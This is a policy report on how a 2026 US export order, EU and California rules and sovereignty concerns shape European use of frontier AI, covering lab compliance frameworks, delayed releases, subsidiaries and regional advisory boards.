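
### What buyers say and what they do

Unease about foreign technology was widespread in Germany before the order. *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025), a November 2025 survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom, found that 89% of companies importing digital goods or services felt dependent on them. ZEW's *Digital Sovereignty*, a September 2025 survey of about 1,100 German companies, found that companies felt more dependent on foreign software and generative AI than in 2024.

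In Germany, the technology people say they want often differs from what they use. In a survey of the German public, Bitkom (2026) found that 72% thought the country relied too much on the United States for AI, and 67% would like to use a German AI. Yet 71% of those who used AI used ChatGPT. Among German companies that buy cloud services, only 8% would prefer an American provider, but 71% have one, according to Bitkom.

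The best evidence on business use after the cut-off is Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026), a representative telephone survey of 603 German companies with at least 20 employees. Between early July and mid-August, interviewers asked each company which AI applications it used. The percentages are shares of the companies that use AI, and a company could name several products.

| Application | Country of developer | 2025 | 2026 |
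|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | 70% | 76% |
| Microsoft Copilot | United States | 28% | 35% |
| Google Gemini | United States | 22% | 28% |
| Meta's Llama | United States | Not given | 8% |
| SAP's AI functions | Germany | Not given | 6% |
| Claude | United States | Not given | 3% |
| DeepSeek | China | Not given | 2% |
| Alibaba's Qwen | China | Not given | 1% |
| Mistral AI's models | France | Not given | 0% |

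These figures suggest that companies did not rush away from American suppliers, but they don't prove that the order had no effect. Companies take months to change suppliers, and American products might have grown faster without the order. Only 3% of the companies used Claude, so few of them would have lost anything in June. Some may also use a Chinese or French model without knowing it, because it runs inside another company's software.

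Software developers can switch faster through services like OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one API. Between the week when Anthropic released Fable 5 and the last full week of June, Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%.

The fall looks smaller in absolute terms. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 6%, from 6.0 trillion tokens a week to 5.6 trillion, while total traffic grew from about 29 trillion to 32 trillion. Anthropic was still handling more than the 4.6 trillion it had handled in the week before Fable 5 came out. Z.ai had also just released a new model, GLM-5.2, which would have attracted developers anyway.

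Price explains much of the interest in Chinese models, which overtook American ones on OpenRouter in March. Gordon reports that a million output tokens cost $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 with Fable 5, about 14 times as much. V4 performed roughly as well as the American models of February and March 2026, which is good enough for many jobs. Investors expected Z.ai to benefit, and its shares rose by more than 30% on the first trading day after the cut-off.

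Price also appears to be the reason for one reported change of supplier. A column that the Chinese business site Huxiu republished in November describes a customer that replaced Mistral AI's models with the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, ran them on European servers, and halved its costs. This is a second-hand account of a single customer. If it is accurate, the customer left a European developer and kept its data in Europe, so fear of an American cut-off can't have motivated the change.

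Anthropic's sales are an equally poor measure of foreign trust. Its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in the year before the order, according to Birchall. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's overall growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but he expected it to recover in the fourth. Lost trust could have contributed to the slowdown, but so could competition, prices or a shortage of computing power.

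### Chinese models on European servers

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if the model's developer closes or a government bans new exports. Chinese open models therefore address the problem of June 2026, and several European providers that advertise digital sovereignty offer them. Mistral AI, for example, offers GLM alongside its own models.

Hosting a model on local servers does not change what it learned in training. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked models from these European providers about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan, and collected more than 4,400 answers. GLM, as offered by Mistral AI, gave propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English.

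Mistral AI's Medium model also failed part of the test. In Chinese, 69 of its 70 answers denied that there were camps in Xinjiang, but none of its French or English answers did. A model's country of origin is therefore an unreliable guide to its answers.

These failures matter a great deal to a school, a newspaper or a foreign ministry, though hardly at all to a company that uses a model to sort invoices. Any user of a downloaded model also depends on the original developer for better versions. If Z.ai stopped publishing its weights, European users would keep GLM-5.2 but gradually fall behind.

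### Sovereign AI plans

The EU plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running models, costing about €30 billion. Von der Leyen gave this figure at the Dublin summit in November and said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua. AI Frontiers had noted in June that the EU had scaled down its gigafactory plans and repeatedly delayed a law on cloud computing and AI.

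Britain set aside up to £500 million in 2025 for a Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies and research. It has also counted on American investment, but Birchall reports that OpenAI paused its plan for a British data centre, part of its Stargate programme, citing regulatory uncertainty and high energy costs. South Korea is running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models.

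The European sums are small compared with what the labs spend. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent computing capacity. The €30 billion budget for all seven gigafactories would cover that contract for roughly two years. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at about $800 billion, more than the EU's €500 billion goal for all its technology.

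Governments can still buy useful protection without matching these sums. New Space Economy's *Why Does the Anthropic Restriction Make Sovereign AI Harder to Ignore* (2026) separates dependence into layers, such as models, computing capacity and data. A government can protect itself better in some layers than in others.

| Layer | What a sovereign programme can provide | What still depends on others |
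|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral AI's models, or open weights that nobody can withdraw | The strongest models are American, and many of the best open ones are Chinese |
| Computing centres | Gigafactories and national supercomputers | American AI chips |
| Cloud services | European providers such as Finland's UpCloud | Most large customers' existing software runs on American clouds |
| Continuity | A second model, tested and ready | The replacement may be weaker, or also American |
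| Data | Storage under local law | Questions sent to a foreign model still leave local control |

Chips are the weakest point. A gigafactory with American chips could keep running an open model during a ban like the one in June, because the ban would not affect chips already installed. But the United States could restrict the next delivery. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set similar restrictions, giving much of eastern Europe less favourable access to advanced chips than western Europe.

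American labs also depend on other countries. AI Frontiers points out that the chip supply chain passes through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that the labs need foreign revenue and computing capacity. It suggests that these countries act together, for example by pooling their purchases as European governments did for the Eurofighter jet. It also recommends that Europe host more of the labs' computing, so that cutting Europe off would be expensive for American companies.

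Hosting data centres would give Europe some bargaining power, but it would not have stopped the June order. Anthropic obeyed that order under threat of criminal and civil penalties, even though it meant withdrawing its two newest models from every market that day. Europe's bargaining power would have to work before an order was issued, by giving the labs and their investors a reason to lobby Washington against it.

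### Whether Europe should build frontier models

European leaders disagree about how much of this money should go towards building the most advanced models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, argued in October that leaving these models to the United States and China would be "a fundamental mistake". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports Mensch's estimate that Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Mensch also argued that the owner of a closed model can set its price, limit its uses and decide which versions stay available.

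Von der Leyen, by contrast, argues that Europe can gain most by using frontier AI throughout its economy, whoever builds it. The head of Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI software for lawyers, agrees. Mistral AI sells models and Legora buys them, so both companies have a stake in the debate.

The June order supports Mensch on one point, that an economy built on American models could lose access to them through another government's decision. A European model several months behind the best would still keep a business running for most uses, so this risk alone doesn't mean Europe must match the best models. A frontier model matters more for cyber defence, where attackers may have the strongest tools.

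Money is a bigger obstacle for Mensch's plan. Investors valued Mistral AI at €21 billion in September, and the company plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. According to AI Frontiers, Meta expected to invest $125 billion in 2026 alone, and its models still lagged behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A European developer could perhaps achieve more with less money, but subsidies on the scale of the gigafactories are unlikely to close the gap.

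### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) called the June order a potentially major setback for Anthropic's planned share offering. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It expected any delay to come mainly from regulators' questions about the new risk rather than from investors losing interest.

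Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and applied to list on Nasdaq, so the order did not stop the offering. About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks. The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Several of the risks come from governments:

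- **The Pentagon dispute.** Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.
- **Political retaliation.** The company warns that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas.
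- **New export controls.** The Commerce Department could bring back restrictions like those of June.
- **Rules that diverge between countries.** The United States could limit service to customers with links to China, and China could respond with restrictions of its own, as Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, explains.

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the warnings about politics and export controls. It also reports that Anthropic plans to continue its advocacy, even though the company warns in the filing that officials might treat it worse because of its views.

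A prospectus lists what a company considers possible, so it is poor evidence of what has happened. Companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes, and such warnings help protect them from shareholder lawsuits. Anthropic's finances showed no crisis. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

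### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November, three weeks after the prospectus came out, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as The Next Web reported that month. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

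The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also object that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development if its models became too dangerous.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the factual part of the accusation. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. It also does not plan to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. It argues that less careful companies would take its place if it stopped. This could be true, but every lab can make the same argument, and investors can't easily check which lab is careful.

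On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. The delay shows that the company will hold back its own work somewhat for safety without waiting for its rivals to do the same, though this is a much smaller commitment than the one it dropped.

The statement and the Pentagon's designation damage Anthropic's reputation for opposite reasons. The Pentagon objected to limits the company put on its model, while the signatories think the company limits itself too little. A buyer who shares the Pentagon's view might choose a supplier with fewer restrictions, but one who agrees with the signatories has no obvious alternative, since Anthropic's main rivals are also trying to automate AI research.

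## How developers change their products, contracts and legal structure

Frontier labs have responded to government pressure mainly by changing their documents, release dates, contracts and company structure. OpenAI and Anthropic each use one safety framework for both Californian and European law. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models late in Europe, mostly because of data-protection law, but they did not delay any of their public models there in the first five months of 2026. These measures reduce legal risk in Europe much more than they protect anyone from another American cut-off.

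### One safety framework for several laws

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It is the framework that SB 53 requires the company to publish, and also the public summary of the fuller framework that the Code requires. Its definitions combine California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage with the EU's four categories of risk.

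The table compares the document with SB 53's rules on frameworks, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Part of OpenAI's framework | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers of risk for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Thresholds required | Measurable tiers required |
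| Safeguards, and a decision on whether to release | Required | Required |
| Protection of model weights | Required for unreleased weights | Required until the lab publishes or deletes the weights |
| Procedure for incidents | Required | Required |
| Yearly review | Required | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | Not required | Required |
| Check every six months on whether to update the Model Report | Not required | Updates required for the most capable models, with exceptions |
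| Models that evade oversight when used inside the company | Required | Less clear for models that the lab never releases |
| Public explanation of major changes within 30 days | Required | Changelog goes to the AI Office within five business days |

Most of the document therefore serves both laws, though a lab still needs at least two versions of some documents. The main difference is who reads the results. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California requires labs to publish reports on their websites, while the AI Act has them report to regulators. California lets a lab redact trade secrets, but a signatory of the Code must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report unless national-security law requires redactions.

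OpenAI's section on harmful manipulation is the least developed. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four of its named risks, but OpenAI describes three tiers for each of the others and none for manipulation, and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. This is plausible, since an influence campaign depends on how people use thousands of answers. However, the Code allows criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the four. The published document also has no forecast of when OpenAI's models will reach a higher tier, although the Code calls for one. The AI Office's confidential version may include both the manipulation tiers and the forecast.

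Some duties don't fit into a safety framework. Under the transparency chapter of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a lab keeps each model's documentation for ten years and normally responds within 14 days to requests from companies that build on the model. The lab also needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data for the EU, and regular summaries of internal risks for California.

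Both sets of rules allow some shortcuts. California accepts a system card, the technical report that many labs already publish with a new model, if it contains the required information. The Code lets a lab refer to documents it has already sent and sometimes cover several models in one report. A lab can also file a full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one on time and the AI Office thinks the lab is acting in good faith.

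Anthropic had already published a similar document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. The company said it would use the framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" and keep its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The announcement covered cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation, probably because of the EU, since California does not require it.

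Keeping a voluntary policy separate gives a lab more freedom to change it. SB 53 requires a large lab to follow the framework it publishes under the law, but the lab chooses which commitments to include, and the law doesn't bind it to promises it makes elsewhere. Anthropic argued in December that the law would stop labs from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. Two months later, it revised its separate voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

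### Late, reduced and withheld releases

The best evidence on late releases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%.

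The researchers used public sources to judge the main cause of each of 68 delays and non-releases. They attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other problems, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. These judgements are tentative, because a company would often rather blame a regulator than admit that its product wasn't ready.

Britain is a more informative comparison because its data-protection law is broadly similar to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). GovAI thinks the EU had more delays than Britain because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. The most common difficulty was training on personal data. Models that handled images, sound or video faced more obstacles than text-only models.

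Individual cases show how much a lab can vary its response:

- **Meta** delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) describes how Meta put off upgrades to its Llama AI in Europe in June 2024, citing the GDPR and scrutiny from the Irish data-protection regulator. Later that year, the licence terms for Meta's image-reading Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, though Europeans could use products that others had built on them.
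- **OpenAI** released ChatGPT's advanced voice feature across the EU only in October 2024. Press reports had linked the delay to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions. That ban covers only workplaces and education, as Taylor Wessing points out, so legal uncertainty is a better explanation than the ban itself.
- **Anthropic** brought Claude 3 Opus to its European web app 71 days late, at a time when it ranked as the most capable model. European software developers could use the model through the API from the first day.

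The Claude case shows how a partial release limits the cost of a delay. If a lab expected €10 million a month from European subscribers, a 71-day delay would cost it about €23 million in sales, but it could keep earning from business customers. Holding back the app also avoids only some of the legal risk. A web app that collects conversations from the public raises more data-protection questions than an API for companies. But a model available through the API is already on the EU market, so delaying the app would not postpone the AI Act's duties for models.

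A developer may still have those duties even if it doesn't release a model anywhere, because the Act may also cover some internal models, according to Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

In GovAI's figures, nearly nine in ten language models reached the EU without a recorded delay. Kroet wrote in September 2025 that major technology products typically arrive there three to five months after they reach the United States, which may still be true of phones and apps.

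Delays have also become rarer. GovAI suggests this is because labs now have more experienced compliance teams, want more customers and have clearer guidance from regulators. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. However, the study covers only the first ten months of the Act's duties for models. It ends before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers, so it can't show how labs have behaved since then.

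GovAI thinks that, after the June order, American national-security policy may be a greater barrier than European regulation. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU's wait for one restricted model had ended.

In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), GovAI researcher John Lidiard says that policymakers should weigh delayed access when they design AI rules. The EU is considering changes to its data rules that would make AI development easier, but Markeviciute warns that the EU's review of copyright law could cause new delays.

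### Keeping data in Europe

A lab can also promise to store European customers' data in Europe. OpenAI began offering this to API, business and education customers in February 2025. Storing data in Europe makes a lab's service easier to sell to hospitals, banks and public bodies, and reduces the legal risk of sending personal data across the Atlantic.

A lab that must process requests in one region can't send them to idle chips elsewhere, so it has to pay for spare capacity in that region. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged 10% more per token to guarantee that processing would stay in the United States, which gives a rough idea of the expense.

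A regulator can object to training on personal data wherever the servers are, so local storage does not solve the problem behind most European delays. It also offers little protection from the American government. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. An export order applies to the company that runs the model, so a bank that keeps its records in Frankfurt could still lose access to the model that processes them.

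### A European subsidiary

A provider outside the EU can meet the AI Act's requirement for a local contact by appointing an authorised representative. OpenAI's framework goes further by naming OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU, making it responsible for complying with the Code, and giving its board oversight of systemic risk. If the AI Office accepts this arrangement, OpenAI does not need a separate representative, who would have to report suspected violations by OpenAI.

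The Irish company has already helped OpenAI under data-protection law. In February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the company as OpenAI's only establishment in the EU (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). That made the Irish regulator the lead authority for the whole bloc. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million Italian fine against OpenAI because Italy's regulator lost authority over the case when the Irish one took over.

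OpenAI keeps this protection only if its Irish office actually makes decisions about how the company processes personal data. OpenAI employs more than 120 people there and plans to hire 450 more. The new jobs include sales staff and engineers who help customers, as well as privacy engineers. The company would probably need many of these people anyway, so most of its spending on Irish staff is not a compliance cost.

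The AI Act offers no similar choice of regulator for general-purpose models, since the AI Office supervises them all. But having the subsidiary as the provider could lower the maximum fine if only the provider's own turnover counts. Google could make the same argument. The Commission could respond that the American company is the real provider because it trains the models and makes the important decisions.

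### Refusing customers by ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled by owners from countries where it does not sell its products, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. A Swedish carmaker majority-owned by a Chinese company would lose access even if all its staff worked in Sweden.

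Anthropic gave two reasons: Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries are, and customers could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could affect hundreds of millions in revenue and was the first time a major American lab had publicly banned firms based on their ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI had blocked API access from China the year before, so TRT World's narrower claim is the correct one.

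Anthropic's ownership rule reduces the risk that it supplies a foreign military through a subsidiary, and supports its case in Washington for strong export controls. But Anthropic was still subject to the June 2026 order, which was based on each user's nationality, while an ownership check shows only who controls the customer's company. A French firm with no Chinese shareholders would pass Anthropic's check, but its French employees would still count as foreign nationals under the order.

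The lab also has to investigate who owns its customers. Ownership can pass through several holding companies, and a sale of shares can take a customer over the 50% threshold. A minority stake may also count if it gives the owner control, and control is harder to check than a percentage.

### Contracts and fallback models

A contract can specify who pays if an export order interrupts service, though it can't require the lab to break the order. A customer can ask for immediate notice, a refund for unused service, the right to end the contract early and help moving its data. The lab will want a clause that lets it suspend a model at once if a government orders it to. These terms protect the lab from lawsuits and, although they don't restore the service, keep the customer from paying for what it doesn't receive.

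Only a working substitute does that. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers on how to handle the June cut-off, and its advice also works as a plan for the next one:

1. **Find every connection to the model.** Some are indirect, such as a sales program or coding tool that calls the model automatically, or a second supplier that passes requests on.
2. **Check where requests go if the model fails.** Software may refer to a model by an alias, switch to the newest version without asking or fall back on another restricted model.
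3. **Check the replacement.** It may handle data differently, or break a promise to a customer or a rule for the industry.
4. **Switch and keep records.** The company should note when it stopped using the restricted model and what it used instead.

In June, many customers could move to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect. Switching to another model from the same developer is the cheapest fallback because the contract and much of the software stay the same, but it fails if the government restricts the whole company. In that case, the customer needs to sign a contract with a second supplier or pay for the hardware to run an open-weight model.

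Labs gain from helping customers prepare for a cut-off, because a customer with a tested fallback has less reason to avoid the best model. The same preparation also makes it easier for customers to switch to a competitor for a better price.

### What compliance costs

Nobody has published a reliable figure for what the AI Act costs a frontier developer. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. But that estimate covers products such as hiring software, not the duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

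The cost of a safety framework depends much more on the number of models and laws it covers than on the developer's sales. Suppose a lab spends €50 million a year, made up of €30 million for 100 specialists and €20 million for outside evaluators and lawyers. If its turnover is €20 billion, the programme costs 0.25% of turnover and one-twelfth of the maximum EU fine. The same programme would cost a smaller lab with a turnover of €200 million 25% of its turnover.

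The GDPR offers evidence of what a broad European technology law can do to a market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the apps left the store because of the law, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using an economic model, the paper estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

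Frontier labs are unlikely to leave in such numbers. Many app makers earned little, so even a small fixed cost could exceed an app's profit. A lab can spread the cost over millions of customers, and it would give up far more revenue by leaving Europe. The AI Act's heaviest duties also apply to very few companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed these duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, although they warned that the compute threshold could soon include many more models. In GovAI's data, the labs mostly delayed particular releases and did not leave the market.

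Another finding about the GDPR may apply better to the AI Act. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors soon after the law took effect, and that the market for these suppliers became more concentrated. Rules with high fixed costs could likewise strengthen the largest AI labs, even if none of them leaves the EU. The Code lets smaller companies report in less detail, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

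Surveys of smaller companies suggest larger costs, but they measure the effects of delays. In *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, Jones (2025) reported that nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% in the United States. The App Association, the trade group behind the survey, estimated that small firms in the EU and UK lose an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year from delayed AI models and launches.

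These are companies' own estimates, collected by a group that represents them. The high American figure also shows that many firms blame regulation for delays even without the AI Act. The labs released most of their models in Europe on time, so late access to language models alone probably doesn't explain losses this large. The survey is better evidence of frustration among small companies than of what the Act costs OpenAI or Google.

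### The case for common rules

Some labs argue that regulation can help them. A lab that tests its models carefully spends more money and may release them later than a rival that skips the tests. A law that requires the tests removes the rival's advantage. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law requires practices that, in its view, responsible labs already follow. When deciding to sign the EU's Code, Anthropic argued that flexible safety standards could preserve innovation and help more people use AI.

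Existing practice supports part of this argument. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed published safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September 2025. Each company had therefore done some of the work before California's law took effect or the EU could impose fines. Common rules also reduce costs when governments accept the same document, as with OpenAI's framework.

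But when the Code came out, CSET found that existing frameworks did not meet the new rules. OpenAI, for example, still has to add tiers for manipulation. Developers also lose the savings from common rules where governments require different things, such as public reports in California and confidential ones in the EU. A lab that already has a large safety team gains the most from common rules, which is a good reason to treat its support for them with some caution.

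### A standards body run by the labs

Developers also try to influence the rules before they have to comply with them. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law under which developers would test models for four kinds of risk and publish summaries of the results. Companies that complied could still be liable under state law. That provision could cost Anthropic money, so the proposal isn't simply an attempt to weaken regulation. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called at the UN Security Council for national and international standards.

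That month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning their own standards body, according to a report by The Information described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order to provide it did not get enough support inside the administration.

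The labs modeled their plan on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The labs' plan has no government supervisor, and reports did not say what the new body could do to a company that broke its standards. If there is no penalty, a lab could leave as soon as a standard became inconvenient.

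Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg both criticised self-regulation that September. Their criticism is strong for decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model, because a lab's commercial interest then conflicts directly with safety. The new body could be more useful for technical work that governments have not finished, such as creating a common form for reporting incidents or a way to judge auditors' competence. The White House Accord increases the need for auditors because its signatories promised to engage one by 31 December 2026. The new body may not exist by then to certify any.

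Standards from the labs' own organisation would not replace the labs' legal duties. The AI Office could treat a good test as evidence that a company meets the state of the art, but the organisation's certificate would not bind the Office. A purely private standard also could not replace California's rules on incident reports, though a federal standard could.

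## Regional advisory boards and political appointments

A regional advisory board is a group of outside or local figures a company appoints to advise on, or sometimes oversee, its business in one region. The clearest examples are in the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Frontier labs have relied more on hiring people with political experience. Such a board could not have stopped the US order of June 2026, and it can reduce an EU fine only by helping a lab avoid a violation or end it sooner.

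### How an advisory board works

A company can design an advisory board almost as it likes. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the design into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it needs. At an American lab with a European board, the process would typically look like this:

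1. **The company picks the members.** An executive in the region proposes names, often former politicians, officials or business leaders, and headquarters approves them.
2. **The members see what the company shows them.** They sign a confidentiality agreement and get a briefing before each meeting. Unless they have a right to see documents, they may never hear about a failed safety test or a letter from the AI Office.
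3. **They advise an executive.** This could be the chief executive, or a regional sales chief who has no say in how the lab trains its models.
4. **The advice usually stays private.** Outsiders can't tell whether the company followed it.
5. **The company decides.** Members who disagree can keep arguing or resign, perhaps publicly.

Whether a board's decisions are binding matters most when a government applies pressure, because a company facing prosecution has a strong reason to ignore advice that would worsen its legal position.

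A board of directors has more power than an advisory board because it has legal authority over the company and can reject its managers' plans. But an American parent company can normally replace the directors of its European subsidiary, so they can defy the parent only until it replaces them.

### Five boards, from least to most powerful

| Body | Members | What it advises or governs | Stated power |
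|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's European Steering Committee | 18 people from companies, universities and non-profits | The Partnership itself, not a lab | Recommends actions |
| Google Cloud's European Advisory Board | Five people from business and the military | Google Cloud's leadership | Advises |
| Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council | 11 Americans with experience in security and public policy | Anthropic | Advises |
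| Advisory board of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Five EU citizens, three of whom work for Amazon | A separate European cloud | Advises and "provides accountability", with a legal duty to the European business |
| Microsoft's European board of directors | European nationals who work for Microsoft's Irish subsidiary | Microsoft's data centres in Europe | Governs |

Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has 140 partner organisations, 25 of them with headquarters in the EU or the UK. It lists staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon as members of its European Steering Committee, alongside groups that want stricter enforcement of the AI Act, such as The Future Society. According to Partnership on AI's *European Steering Committee*, the committee meets regularly and advises on the non-profit's work in Europe, including work on the EU's Code of Practice. No lab has to consider the committee's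 advice, but the labs' staff can hear how critics read the Code before the AI Office applies it to the labs.

**Google Cloud.** The head of Google Cloud in Europe, the Middle East and Africa announced a European advisory board in November 2025. *Google Cloud Europe establishes new European Advisory Board* (Brady, 2025) calls the board a "vital feedback channel" that will meet periodically to discuss products, market entry, policy and sustainability. Its chair is Jim Snabe, who also chairs the German engineering company Siemens. Three other members have held senior posts in consumer goods, banking and shopping centres, and the fifth is a former British military commander.

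The board's members know what large European customers want, but Brady's descriptions of them don't mention any AI safety work. The board advises Google Cloud, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini, so advice on how to test the model would have to pass from one part of Alphabet to another.

Anthropic's council is national rather than regional. The company created it to help the US government and "closely allied democracies" keep a technological lead (Anthropic, 2025). Its first eleven members include two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting defence secretary. They help the company find uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, and strengthen its partnerships with government.

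The announcement gives the council no power to approve or block anything. One member, Richard Fontaine, also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says the trust and the stockholders elect the company's directors, so Fontaine had more formal power as a trustee than as an adviser.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has an advisory board for its European Sovereign Cloud, which it runs separately from its other clouds. AWS calls the board independent, although three of its five members are Amazon employees: an engineering director, a senior lawyer and the head of AWS's public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The two outsiders are Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general who held a senior NATO command, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive. Amazon had originally planned a board of four with at least one outsider.

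The advisory board's members must by law act in the best interest of AWS's European cloud. They advise on its security, access controls and ability to operate independently during a disruption, but AWS does not say that they can veto decisions.

AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the companies behind the board as a German parent with three subsidiaries, which employ the staff, own the infrastructure and hold the security certificates. The parent's two managing directors must act in its interests. However, the parent is a GmbH, a type of private company whose owners can normally give its managing directors binding instructions under German law, and Amazon ultimately owns it. EU customers sign their contracts with a different AWS company, in Luxembourg.

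Microsoft says a board made up entirely of European nationals has governed its European data centres since 26 June 2025. The board's members work for Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, which owns all of Microsoft's data-centre businesses in Europe. They have real authority but, as employees, little independence from Microsoft, whereas the two outsiders at AWS are independent of Amazon but can only advise.

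### Why the labs have few regional boards

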